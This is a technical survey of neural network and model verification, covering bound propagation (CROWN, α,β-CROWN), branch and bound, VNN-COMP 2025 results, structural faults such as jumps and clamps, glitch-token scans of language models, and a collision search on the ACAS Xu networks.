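CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for whole networks. It starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a weighted sum of the neurons one layer back, and CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain:

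output ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

The minimum over a box of inputs is then easy to find, because each input takes the low end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the high end if the coefficient is negative. Almost all of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

### Choosing the lower line

The lower line in the example could have had a different slope. With slope α, the upper bound on y is x + 1 − αx, which is at most 2 − α. A slope of 1 gives the exact answer of 1, while a slope of 0 gives 2. But if the network added the two neurons' outputs instead of subtracting one, its lower bound would be −α, and the best slope would be 0. The best slope for a neuron therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses its output.

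The original CROWN fixes each slope by a simple rule. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time and the bound will still be sound.

Even the best slopes can leave a gap. Take

z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x), again for x from −1 to 1.

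The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0. Interval arithmetic gives 1.5, and linear bounds with the best possible slope give 0.75. The remaining error comes from bounding the two neurons separately. Some tools bound several neurons jointly, but doing this throughout a network is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) does it for only a few neurons, picked by the rules that tools already use to decide where to split. Adding this method to an existing verifier, Marabou, let it solve 49% more queries on small digit-recognition networks and cut the running time by 17%.

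### Splitting on neurons

Branch and bound can close the gap completely. Instead of halving the input range, the tool picks a neuron and considers separately the cases where its input is negative and where it isn't. Within each case, that neuron's ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. Splitting z on the sign of x gives

- for x below 0, z = ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at most 0.5;
- for x from 0 up, z = 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

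A single split has lowered the bound from 0.75 to the true maximum. A tool trying to prove that z never exceeds 0.6 would fail before the split and succeed after it.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small network whose output should never fall below −2.5. The first bounds on the output can't rule out a violation, and they yield a suspected counterexample. Running the network on it shows a false alarm, so the tool splits the problem in two on a neuron. Both halves also give false alarms, and the tool splits each of them. Of the four resulting cases, the bounds prove the property in two, one gives another false alarm and the last gives a real counterexample. The search takes seven rounds of bounding and several behavioural tests. Starting with the half that looked worse would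 have taken two fewer rounds. On 690 problems with image classifiers, this ordering made the search up to 80 times faster, mainly where a counterexample existed.

When the property is true, the tool has no such shortcut and must finish every branch. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five image classifiers. They found that bounds nearly always improve from one split to the next, so their tool splits on several neurons at once and goes back if it has split too far. This cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

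The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes the sign conditions from the splits in its bound calculation. This lets it process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Why exact checking is hard

Once a tool has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is a linear function, which is quick to check. But there can be too many combinations of signs to check one by one. If the bounds don't determine the signs of fifty neurons' inputs, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion.

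Mixed-integer programming, a standard method for optimisation with yes-or-no choices, can express all of these in one problem. It describes an undecided neuron y = ReLU(x) with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ us, y ≤ x − l(1 − s).

These conditions force y to equal x when s is 1 and to equal 0 when s is 0. If s can also take values in between, they describe the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU, so dropping the yes-or-no choices from the exact problem gives the linear bounds. α,β-CROWN uses the exact form for some smaller networks, but Zhang and colleagues note that such encodings become very slow on large ones.

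Nobody is likely to find a method that is always fast, because the problem is NP-complete. This was proved in 2017 in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. A counterexample is easy to check, which puts the problem in the class NP, and a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in that class. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause is true.

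The encoding is simple enough to write out. For the clause above, use a neuron that calculates

ReLU(c − a − b).

Each clause's neuron gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network subtracts the values of all these neurons from 1, so its first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can be fractions, and a second output rules these out. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of this expression over all the inputs, and the query requires it to be no more than 0. A verifier that could always answer such queries quickly could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

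NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. These problems are small for dedicated 3-SAT solvers, which can solve one with 100 variables in a fraction of a second.

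### How far the tools reached in 2026

The verification contest shows most clearly what current tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track had 16 sets of problems and seven competing tools. In 2026, the contest grew to 24 sets and 13 tools. The tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each problem has a time limit.

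α,β-CROWN came first, as it has every year since 2021. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

The 94% figure is a poor guide to how many properties a team could decide for its own network. Nearly a third of the problems came from one set about very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. Without that set, the share it solved drops to 91%. Proposers also choose problems to suit the contest, often removing those that simple methods can prove. Results for individual sets are more informative than the overall figure.

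| Model | Weights | Input region | Time limit per problem | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A box around variants of one sentence (30 inputs) | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits (2 to 6 inputs) | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | A whole square (2 inputs) | About 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
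| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One level up or down for each of 3,072 colour values | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 (see below) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to 3,072 colour values | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 in each colour value | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
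| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 colour values | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. It decided only 62% of the problems for transformers with about 70,000 weights, although the problems' proposers had made the transformers shallower and replaced an operation that is hard to verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but its result may be unreliable. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest, and the proposers had removed almost every transformer problem with a known counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

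Larger networks need more memory to check. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, bounding a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons took about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, more than the contest's machines have. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory needed on each. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights.

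Proofs are much harder to get than counterexamples. The contest included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient and then tries α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. A team that mainly wants to find faults may get most of the benefit from a good search, with much less effort.

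Some of the tools also gave wrong answers, and a verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier's code. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. SobolBox treats the network as a black box and declares a property true when its samples come nowhere near a violation. This worked on all 32 of the lattice problems, which have only two inputs, but it gave two wrong answers on a set of image generators.

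### Networks trained for verification, and the size of the region

Developers can make a network easier to verify by including the bounds in its training. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way, each with 10,000 properties, one per test image. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of the 60,000 properties overall and 14% of those for the worst network.

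This kind of training reduces accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. When each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, the more accurate of two classifiers for this set got 85% of the unaltered test images right, and the tool could prove 60% both correct and robust. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 58% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of the same images right, but hardly any of their answers can be proved robust.

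These proofs often cover only tiny regions. In one set of problems about a robot's camera, the best tools decided 99 of 100 properties, but the camera moves by only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Proofs over a model's whole working range exist mainly for networks with a handful of inputs, such as the safety certificates in the table. One of the two properties checked for these certificates is that no step leads from an accepted state to a rejected one, which is the second part of k-induction with k = 1.

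For camera images, part of the difficulty is stating the range at all. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that properties involving meaning usually have no formula. For example, nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian. One workaround is to put an image generator in front of the network. In another set of contest problems, a generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The two best tools decided 20 of the 21 problems. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can make from the given range of numbers, but someone still has to check how closely those pictures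 match what a real camera would see.

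## What structural faults do these checks find, and how are they traced?

Many faults in a model show in its mathematical form, whatever the model is for. These structural anomalies include jumps, trends that run the wrong way and divisions by zero. A property that exposes one of them can usually be written in a single line, whereas it is hard to state a property about every picture of a pedestrian.

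| Fault | Mathematical form | Property that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | f approaches different values from the two sides of a point | Changing the input by δ changes f by at most Lδ |
| Reversed trend | x < x′ but f(x) > f(x′), with all other inputs equal | If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Division by zero or near zero | f = g/h, and h reaches or approaches 0 | h stays at least ε away from 0 |
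| Wrapped angle | f(θ + 2π) differs from f(θ) | f(θ + 2π) = f(θ) |
| Saturation | f = min(max(g, a), b), and g leaves the range a to b | g stays between a and b |
| Branch that never runs | No input meets all the conditions leading to the branch | Some input reaches the branch |
| Undefined region | Some inputs meet none of the conditions | Every input meets exactly one condition |

Engineers choose the limits L, ε, a and b. A test can refute most of these properties but not prove them. A single test can, however, prove that a branch is reachable, while only a check of the whole input range can show that no input reaches it.

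### Jumps where two formulas meet

The braking formula's jump at 20 metres per second has a real counterpart in medicine. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, with one equation for children and another for adults. Lim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of estimated and measured GFR in pediatric CKD patients*, applied ten equations to young Korean patients whose filtration rate they had also measured directly. For patients aged 18 and over, a standard children's equation gave an average of 43.9 millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size, and a standard adult equation gave 61.0. A typical patient whose doctor switched equations when they turned 18 would therefore seem to gain about 17 millilitres per minute at the switch.

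Tests can miss this because researchers usually check each equation only on the age group it was written for. A property that compares the two equations at the same age exposes it immediately, but doesn't show which one is wrong. Measurements showed that the patients' true average was about 48, so the children's equation was 4 too low and the adult one 13 too high.

Delanaye, Derain-Dubourg and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating glomerular filtration in young people*, call this an "implausible jump" because the measured rate stays constant from age 2 to about 40. To fix it, they favour a single equation for all ages. Among 1,892 Europeans aged 18 to 25, one such equation typically overestimated the rate by 2.3 units, compared with 17.4 for the adult equation.

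A jump also magnifies rounding errors. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) gives the example of a program that adds 2 to x on one side of a test at x = 2 and leaves x unchanged on the other. In exact arithmetic the answer at 2 is 4. If rounding has made x very slightly larger than 2, the program takes the other branch and returns about 2. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) writes this error as

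|f₁(x) − f₂(x̃)|,

where x is the exact input, x̃ is the rounded one, and f₁ and f₂ are the formulas on the two branches, with f₂ calculated in rounded arithmetic. When the formulas agree at the boundary, the error is about as small as the rounding. Otherwise it is about as large as the jump.

### Reversed trends

A learned model can reverse a trend that holds in its training data. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) shows this with five loan applicants. In the data, a higher income or a longer employment contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, classifies all five correctly. But it offers a large loan to an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a contract of length 9, and only a medium loan if the length is 10.

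Accuracy tests miss the fault because none of the five applicants combines a short contract with an income that high, so training had no examples of that combination either. To find the fault, a test has to compare two applicants who differ only in contract length, with one contract shorter than 10 and the other 10 or longer.

### Division by zero or near zero

Suppose the engineers extend the braking formula to hills. For a road with grip μ and a downhill gradient s, the braking distance is roughly

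v²/(2 × 9.8 × (μ − s)).

At 10 metres per second, with a grip of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.1, this gives a reasonable 25.5 m. On ice, with a grip of 0.1, a gradient of 0.09 gives 510 m and a gradient of 0.11 gives −510 m. The car can't stop on the steeper hill, but a program that brakes when the required distance exceeds the clear road would not brake, because −510 is less than any distance ahead.

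Tests with grips from 0.3 to 0.9 and gradients up to 0.1 miss the fault because μ − s never falls below 0.2. Interval arithmetic finds it with one subtraction. For grips from 0.05 to 0.9 and gradients from −0.15 to 0.15, μ − s lies between −0.1 and 1.05, which includes zero.

If the steepest roads are never icy, the warning may be a false alarm, and the engineers must then write that restriction into the declared range. *Early Simple (Static) Check of (Implementation) Models* (Sexton, 2014), a guide to industrial practice, recommends push-button checks for division by zero while engineers are still building a model. It also warns that checks on numerical values tend to produce more false alarms than other kinds, and so take longer to review.

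Such checks can also prove that a fault is absent. In *Verifying the Mathematical Library of a UAV Autopilot with Frama-C*, Pollien, Garion and colleagues (2021) examined the mathematical library of Paparazzi, an open-source drone autopilot. They proved that its functions on decimal numbers never divide by zero, assuming the arithmetic has no rounding.

### Angles that wrap

Headings of 180° and −180° are the same direction, but the numbers differ by 360°. If an aircraft is heading 179° and its target is −179°, it needs to turn by 2°. Subtracting the heading from the target gives −358°, almost a full circle the wrong way. Averaging the two gives 0°, the opposite direction. A suitable property is that the program never commands a turn of more than 180° either way, and the repair is to add or subtract 360° until the turn is in that range.

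Drawing both headings independently at random would expose this fault in about a quarter of tests. In practice, though, the target is usually close to the current heading. If it is always within 2°, only about one random case in 360 crosses the seam.

Longitude also has a seam, at 180° in the Pacific, which an aircraft flying only over one continent never reaches. In 2007, twelve American F-22 fighters on their first overseas flight lost their navigation, communications and fuel systems there. Neowin's *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the failures to the change from 179.99° west to 180° east, and says the pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii by sight. The manufacturer had a patch within 48 hours, according to Time. The Air Force confirmed only that the navigation software had a problem, so the longitude change is the likely but unconfirmed cause.

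### Saturation that hides differences

Programmers often clamp a value, cutting it off at a lower and an upper limit. Suppose someone clamps D at 100 m because the braking software's display stops there. The software then returns 100 m for every speed above about 33 metres per second, although a car at 40 metres per second needs 143 m. The property that D never falls still holds, because a constant doesn't fall. Checking the value before the clamp exposes the fault.

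A clamp can also hide an error elsewhere. Liang, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software*, found 241 clamps and similar limits in the Paparazzi autopilot. They simulated flights with and without 64 of these limits, and 30 of the 64 affected the flight.

One of these hid a bug. The program works out how far a drone has flown along a straight leg by dividing one whole number by another. The programmers had declared the divisor as an unsigned type, which can't hold negative numbers, so C converts the dividend to an unsigned type too, even when it is negative. A small negative number then becomes a huge positive one. For example, −100 becomes 4,294,967,196, and dividing that by a leg length of 50 gives about 86 million instead of −2. The clamp reduced this to its upper limit, which means that the leg is complete, when the correct result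 was the lower limit of 0.

The drone flew acceptably with the clamp in place. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the simulated drone flew off in the opposite direction. They traced the behaviour to the type of the leg length and added a conversion, after which the drone flew its course again without the clamp. Paparazzi's developers accepted the repair.

Removing clamps one at a time isn't always enough to reveal their effect. The code that sets the take-off speed has two in a row, and either one hides the effect of removing the other. The drone climbed faster only when both were removed.

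### Branches that never run and inputs with no output

Suppose the engineers add a third line to the braking formula, giving longer distances for speeds above 30. The program checks whether the speed is above 30 only after finding that it isn't above 20, so the new line never runs. At 35 metres per second the program still gives the old answer of 111.7 m, which looks plausible. A coverage report would show that no test had run the line, but not whether any test could. A solver can prove that none could, because no speed is both above 30 and not above 20. Sexton lists a mistake in the requirements, a mistake in the code and unwanted functions as likely reasons for logic that no input can reach.

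The opposite fault leaves some inputs without a formula. Suppose the speed sensor reports in steps of 0.1, and a programmer writes one condition for speeds up to 20.0 and another for speeds from 20.1. All 401 possible readings match one of the conditions. Then the company fits a sensor that reports in steps of 0.01, and the nine readings from 20.01 to 20.09 match neither. Depending on the language, the program might crash or return the distance from the previous cycle.

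Pollien and colleagues checked a Paparazzi function that converts one description of a drone's orientation into another. The function has four formulas, each for different inputs. Their tool proved that every valid input meets the conditions for exactly one formula, so no valid input is left uncovered and the answer can't depend on the order in which the program checks the conditions.

### Tracing the fault in the braking formula

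A checker's first report may contain awkward numbers or may not be a real fault, so engineers start by running the real model on the reported case. Suppose the checker reports speeds of 19.63 and 20.07 metres per second, and the model gives distances of 41.27 m and 41.02 m for them. The distance falls as the speed rises, so the counterexample is genuine.

Now suppose a cruder tool, using interval arithmetic, reports the pair 30 and 31 as a possible counterexample. It bounds D between 84.2 and 89.4 m over this whole range, so it can't rule out a fall of up to 5.2 m. But the program gives 84.2 m at 30 and 89.4 m at 31, which is a rise. The report came only from a loose bound, so the engineers can discard the pair.

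Checking the slope helps because it is positive all along both lines, which leaves only the join at 20 to inspect. Discarding one pair of speeds doesn't prove that the others are safe, and splitting the range doesn't help because both speeds can always fall in the same piece.

Sharma and Wehrheim built the replay into an automatic loop, for models whose insides the solver can't read. They train a decision tree to imitate the model, have a solver find cases where the tree reverses the trend, and run the real model on them. If the model doesn't reverse the trend in any of these cases, they add its outputs to the tree's training data and try again. This found reversed trends in 68 of 90 models, compared with 58 for random tests spread evenly over the inputs and 42 for a property-based testing tool. Two of the 68 models came from a learning program that is supposed to enforce the trend, and neither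 of the other methods caught them. But the test methods caught nine models that the loop missed, all trained on data where the models were inaccurate and the tree imitated them badly, so finding no reversed trend in the tree doesn't prove that the model has none.

The next step is to shrink the counterexample to a simpler one. Rounding the speeds from 19.63 and 20.07 to 20 and 20.1 keeps the failure and increases the fall to 1.44 m. Moving the second speed to 20.01 and then to 20.001 gives falls of 1.77 m and 1.80 m. If the curve were steep but continuous, the fall would shrink towards zero as the speeds came together. Here it approaches 1.80 m, so the fault must be a jump.

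Mapping the failing region shows how much the fault matters. In every failing pair, one speed lies between 19.49 and 20 and the other between 20 and 20.50. These limits come from solving for the speed at which each line reaches the other's value at 20. When the model is a large simulation with no formula to solve, engineers can search for the edge instead. *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations* (2014) describes a method that gradually locates a jump along one input at a time. Halving an interval of one metre per second ten times would locate a jump to within a thousandth of a metre per second.

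Comparing the two lines term by term at 20 identifies the responsible term. The distance travelled before the brakes act drops from 14 m to 10 m, while the braking distance rises from 28.57 m to 30.77 m, so the shorter delay makes the total fall. If both lines used a delay of 0.7 seconds, D would rise by 2.2 m at the join.

That change would satisfy the property but leave a jump, as would changing the divisor from 13 to 12. A smoother repair is to take the larger of the two lines at every speed:

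D(v) = max(0.7v + v²/14, 0.5v + v²/13).

Both lines rise with speed, so the larger of them does too. They cross at 36.4 metres per second, so the repair moves the switch from 20 to 36.4. The repaired formula never requires less road than the old one, and requires at most 1.8 m more. The two teams would still have to use their data to settle whether drivers on motorways really react faster.

Finally, the engineers prove the property again for the repaired formula and keep the pair 20 and 20.1 as a test. The repaired formula gives distances of 42.57 m and 42.93 m for this pair. If somebody later moves the switch back to 20, the test fails at once, even if nobody has rerun the proof. Sexton also recommends storing checks that turn up during development and rerunning them later.

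### Faults that a whole class of tests cannot detect

Some faults escape every property of a certain kind, so adding more properties of that kind to the catalogue will not expose them. Li and Hai (2026) prove this in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* for optimization models that language models write from a description in words. An optimization model is used to find the best plan within given limits. For example, a firm may have to move 100 crates. A truck carries 25 for $60 and a van carries 10 for $30, so the cheapest plan is four trucks, at $240.

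Nobody has a correct model to compare with, so Li and Hai test how the best cost responds when they change the numbers. Each number has a role that the description states, and the role limits the possible responses:

- Raising a requirement can't reduce the cost, and raising a capacity can't increase it.
- Setting every requirement to zero must reduce the cost to zero, if costs are all the model counts.
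- Making vans extremely expensive must give the same result as forbidding them, provided the firm can manage without vans.
- Swapping all of the truck's numbers with all of the van's must leave the cost unchanged, if the two differ only in their numbers.

The proofs are short. For example, raising a capacity keeps every plan that was allowed before and may add others, so the best plan can't get worse. A correct model therefore passes every test, and a failure proves a fault. Li and Hai call the tests sound for this reason, although passing them doesn't prove that a model is correct.

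The tests flagged none of the 326 correct models. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of them. It flags a model when a large change in a limit has too little effect on the result, but this also happens in a correct model when the limit isn't restricting the plan. On 6,947 copies with one deliberate error each, the new tests' detection of the errors varied widely. Some of these tests need a trusted outline of the problem's structure, which a user would not normally have.

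| Deliberate error | Caught with a trusted outline | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| "At most" in place of "at least", or the reverse | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit fixed in the code, ignoring the data | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Cost or reward left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
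| Coefficient fixed in the code | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| One coefficient ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Two items' rates swapped | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Constraint that never has any effect | 0% | 0% |

For five basic errors (a reversed goal, a reversed limit, swapped limits, a missing constraint and a missing cost), the overall rate with an outline was 56.1%. Comparing answers with those of a correct model would also have missed some errors. Across the eight kinds of error that the tests can catch according to the theory, 1,321 faulty models still gave the right answer on the original numbers, and the tests caught 40.4% of these.

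The zeros for a doubled objective follow from a proof. Let v(θ) be the best cost when the numbers in the description are θ, and let the faulty model multiply its whole objective by some λ above 0. The same plans are allowed and they rank in the same order, so the faulty model's best cost is λv(θ) for every θ. Then

λv(θ₁) ≤ λv(θ₂) exactly when v(θ₁) ≤ v(θ₂),

λv(θ₁)/λv(θ₂) = v(θ₁)/v(θ₂),

and λv(θ) has the same sign as v(θ). Any test that looks only at signs, orderings or ratios gets the same result from both models. Running more such tests, or better-chosen ones, makes no difference.

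Li and Hai point out that this fault is harmless because the best plan doesn't change. With all prices doubled, the firm still sends four trucks. That holds as long as people use only the plan, but the scale matters if somebody compares the reported $480 with a budget of $300. It matters even more for the braking formula, because the car compares D with a real stretch of road. D can still rise with speed after someone divides every distance by ten, so at least one property has to fix its absolute size. If no car can slow by more than 10 metres per second squared, D must be at least v²/20. At 20 metres per second that is 20 m, but the shrunken formula gives only about 4 m.

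The tests also miss a constraint that has no effect in any tested case, even if it would rule out good plans in other cases. A units error in one coefficient passes every test that changes one number at a time. For example, if the model takes a truck's capacity to be ten times the stated figure, the cost of its plan still falls as the capacity rises, as it should. The swap test can catch this error. Before the swap, the faulty model sends one truck, which it treats as holding 250 crates, at $60. After the swap, it sends one truck, which it treats as holding 100, at $30. A correct model would give $240 both times.

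The guarantee against false alarms also depends on each number's role being labelled correctly. When a language model supplied the labels, the tests flagged 155 of 562 generated models that had the right answer. In 119 of those 155, the model was faithful to the description and a label was wrong. A stricter rule about when to apply the tests removed most of these false alarms, but it also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

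A strong language model asked to judge each model caught more errors than the tests did. On a smaller set, a majority vote of five such judgements caught 93.2% of the errors but wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct models, while the tests caught 47.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged none of the correct models. Li and Hai suggest using both, treating the tests' findings as proved and the judge's as advice.

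### Scanning learned weights for suspects

Engineers can also look for anomalies in a neural network's weights. The best-known example involves language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and store a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Developers often choose the tokens using different text from the training text, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. Their embeddings stay close to their initial values or drift together, and a prompt containing one of these tokens, the most famous being "SolidGoldMagikarp", can produce nonsense.

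Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens without running the model. Some models have separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. For these, they flagged tokens whose reading embedding was unusually short, treating it as an arrow whose length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For models that use one embedding for both, they averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, giving a reference u, and measured how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

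distance = 1 − (e · u)/(‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. In OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, the scan flagged 993 tokens and the prompts confirmed 175. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens the same way confirmed 191. By this measure, more than four in five flagged tokens were false alarms, and the scan missed 16 tokens that the full test confirmed. In other models, the share of flagged tokens confirmed ranged from under 1% to 83%.

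The scan examines only the embeddings, but the model's behaviour also depends on every later layer. A short embedding suggests that a token was rare in training, but no theorem links its length to the output. The 2% cut-off balances computing time against missed tokens. Unlike bound propagation, which also uses the weights, the embedding scan has no property to prove, so it can only identify tokens to test. Even prompting with every token isn't exhaustive, because each token can appear in an unlimited number of prompts.

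Suspect tokens also don't carry over from one model to another. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a faulty token only in GPT-J, probably because GPT-J's training text was less like the text used to build the vocabulary.

Later methods use more evidence, and some run the model during the search. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token. GlitchProber examines attention patterns and the model's middle layers, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025).

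*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* examines only a model's weights, using the matrix that produces the output. In one small model, it found clusters of ethically worrying words, which a scan for neglected tokens isn't designed to find. The paper attributes the clusters to training text that contained these words too often.

Developers can use a scan to compare designs, although it proves nothing about any one token. *MUTANT* (2025) adapted Land and Bartolo's method to two models with vocabularies of similar size, and found far fewer suspect tokens in the model whose vocabulary included some multi-word tokens. Current models still have faulty tokens, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing the problem without retraining, by splitting the text around a faulty token into different tokens.

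## What happened when both methods were tried on the same system?

When a whole-range check finds a fault, tests might have found it too. Finding out requires applying both methods to the same system, which only a few researchers have done. Their results are mixed. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a formal search found kinds of collision that never occurred in 300 million random simulations. On a set of industrial control models, testing found 40 violations, and the formal checker found only 23 of them.

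### Collisions that random simulation missed

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The rules of an early version filled a large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. These networks have become a standard test problem for verifiers. Most verification of them checks single outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can pass such a check and still let the aircraft collide, because the turn may come too late or a later command may undo it. A proof that rules out collisions has to cover the closed loop, meaning the networks together with the two aircraft as they move.

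Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof. Once a second, the networks receive the distance to the intruder, its direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous command. They output one of five commands: carry on, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft obeys every command at once. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. They count as colliding if they come within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally with no vertical separation.

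Positions, speeds and headings vary continuously, so there are too many cases to run one by one. Bak and Tran therefore round them to a grid before passing them to the networks. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same command, so one run of a network finds the command for the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or type, because the method only has to run it. The drawback is that the rounded system differs slightly from the original.

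Most encounters never come close to a collision, so the search starts from the collisions and works backwards. Only relative positions matter, which let Bak and Tran fix the intruder at one point, flying east. On their first and coarsest grid, the unsafe states then divide into

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 parts.

These are 4 squares for the aircraft's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the heading, 5 previous commands and 2 kinds of flight (level, or with the altitude difference changing). From each part, the search repeats two steps:

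- It runs the equations of motion backwards for one second, which gives every state that could have led here under the previous command.
- It runs the networks on each grid cell that those states touch, and keeps only the cells where they would really have given that command.

If no cells remain, no encounter in the rounded system ends in that part. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter from that start with the original networks, without rounding. If the networks avoid the collision, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again.

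On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. In one collision, the intruder was flying at 1,113 feet per second and the aircraft at only 140. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range and kept turning for almost a minute, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In another collision, the aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into danger. Developers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the number of near-collisions across many simulations, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

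For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations under the same favourable assumptions, drawing the starting directions and speeds from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each kind of flight.

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in any unsafe simulation (feet per second) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
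| Fastest own aircraft in a collision from the backward search (feet per second) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

Nearly all the collisions in the simulations involved a fast intruder and a slow aircraft. In level flight, their speeds averaged 998 and 133 feet per second. Seen from 60,760 feet away, the 500-foot circle around an aircraft is less than one degree wide, so most random starts never bring the two aircraft close. When the altitude difference is changing, the aircraft also have to reach the same height at the right moment to collide.

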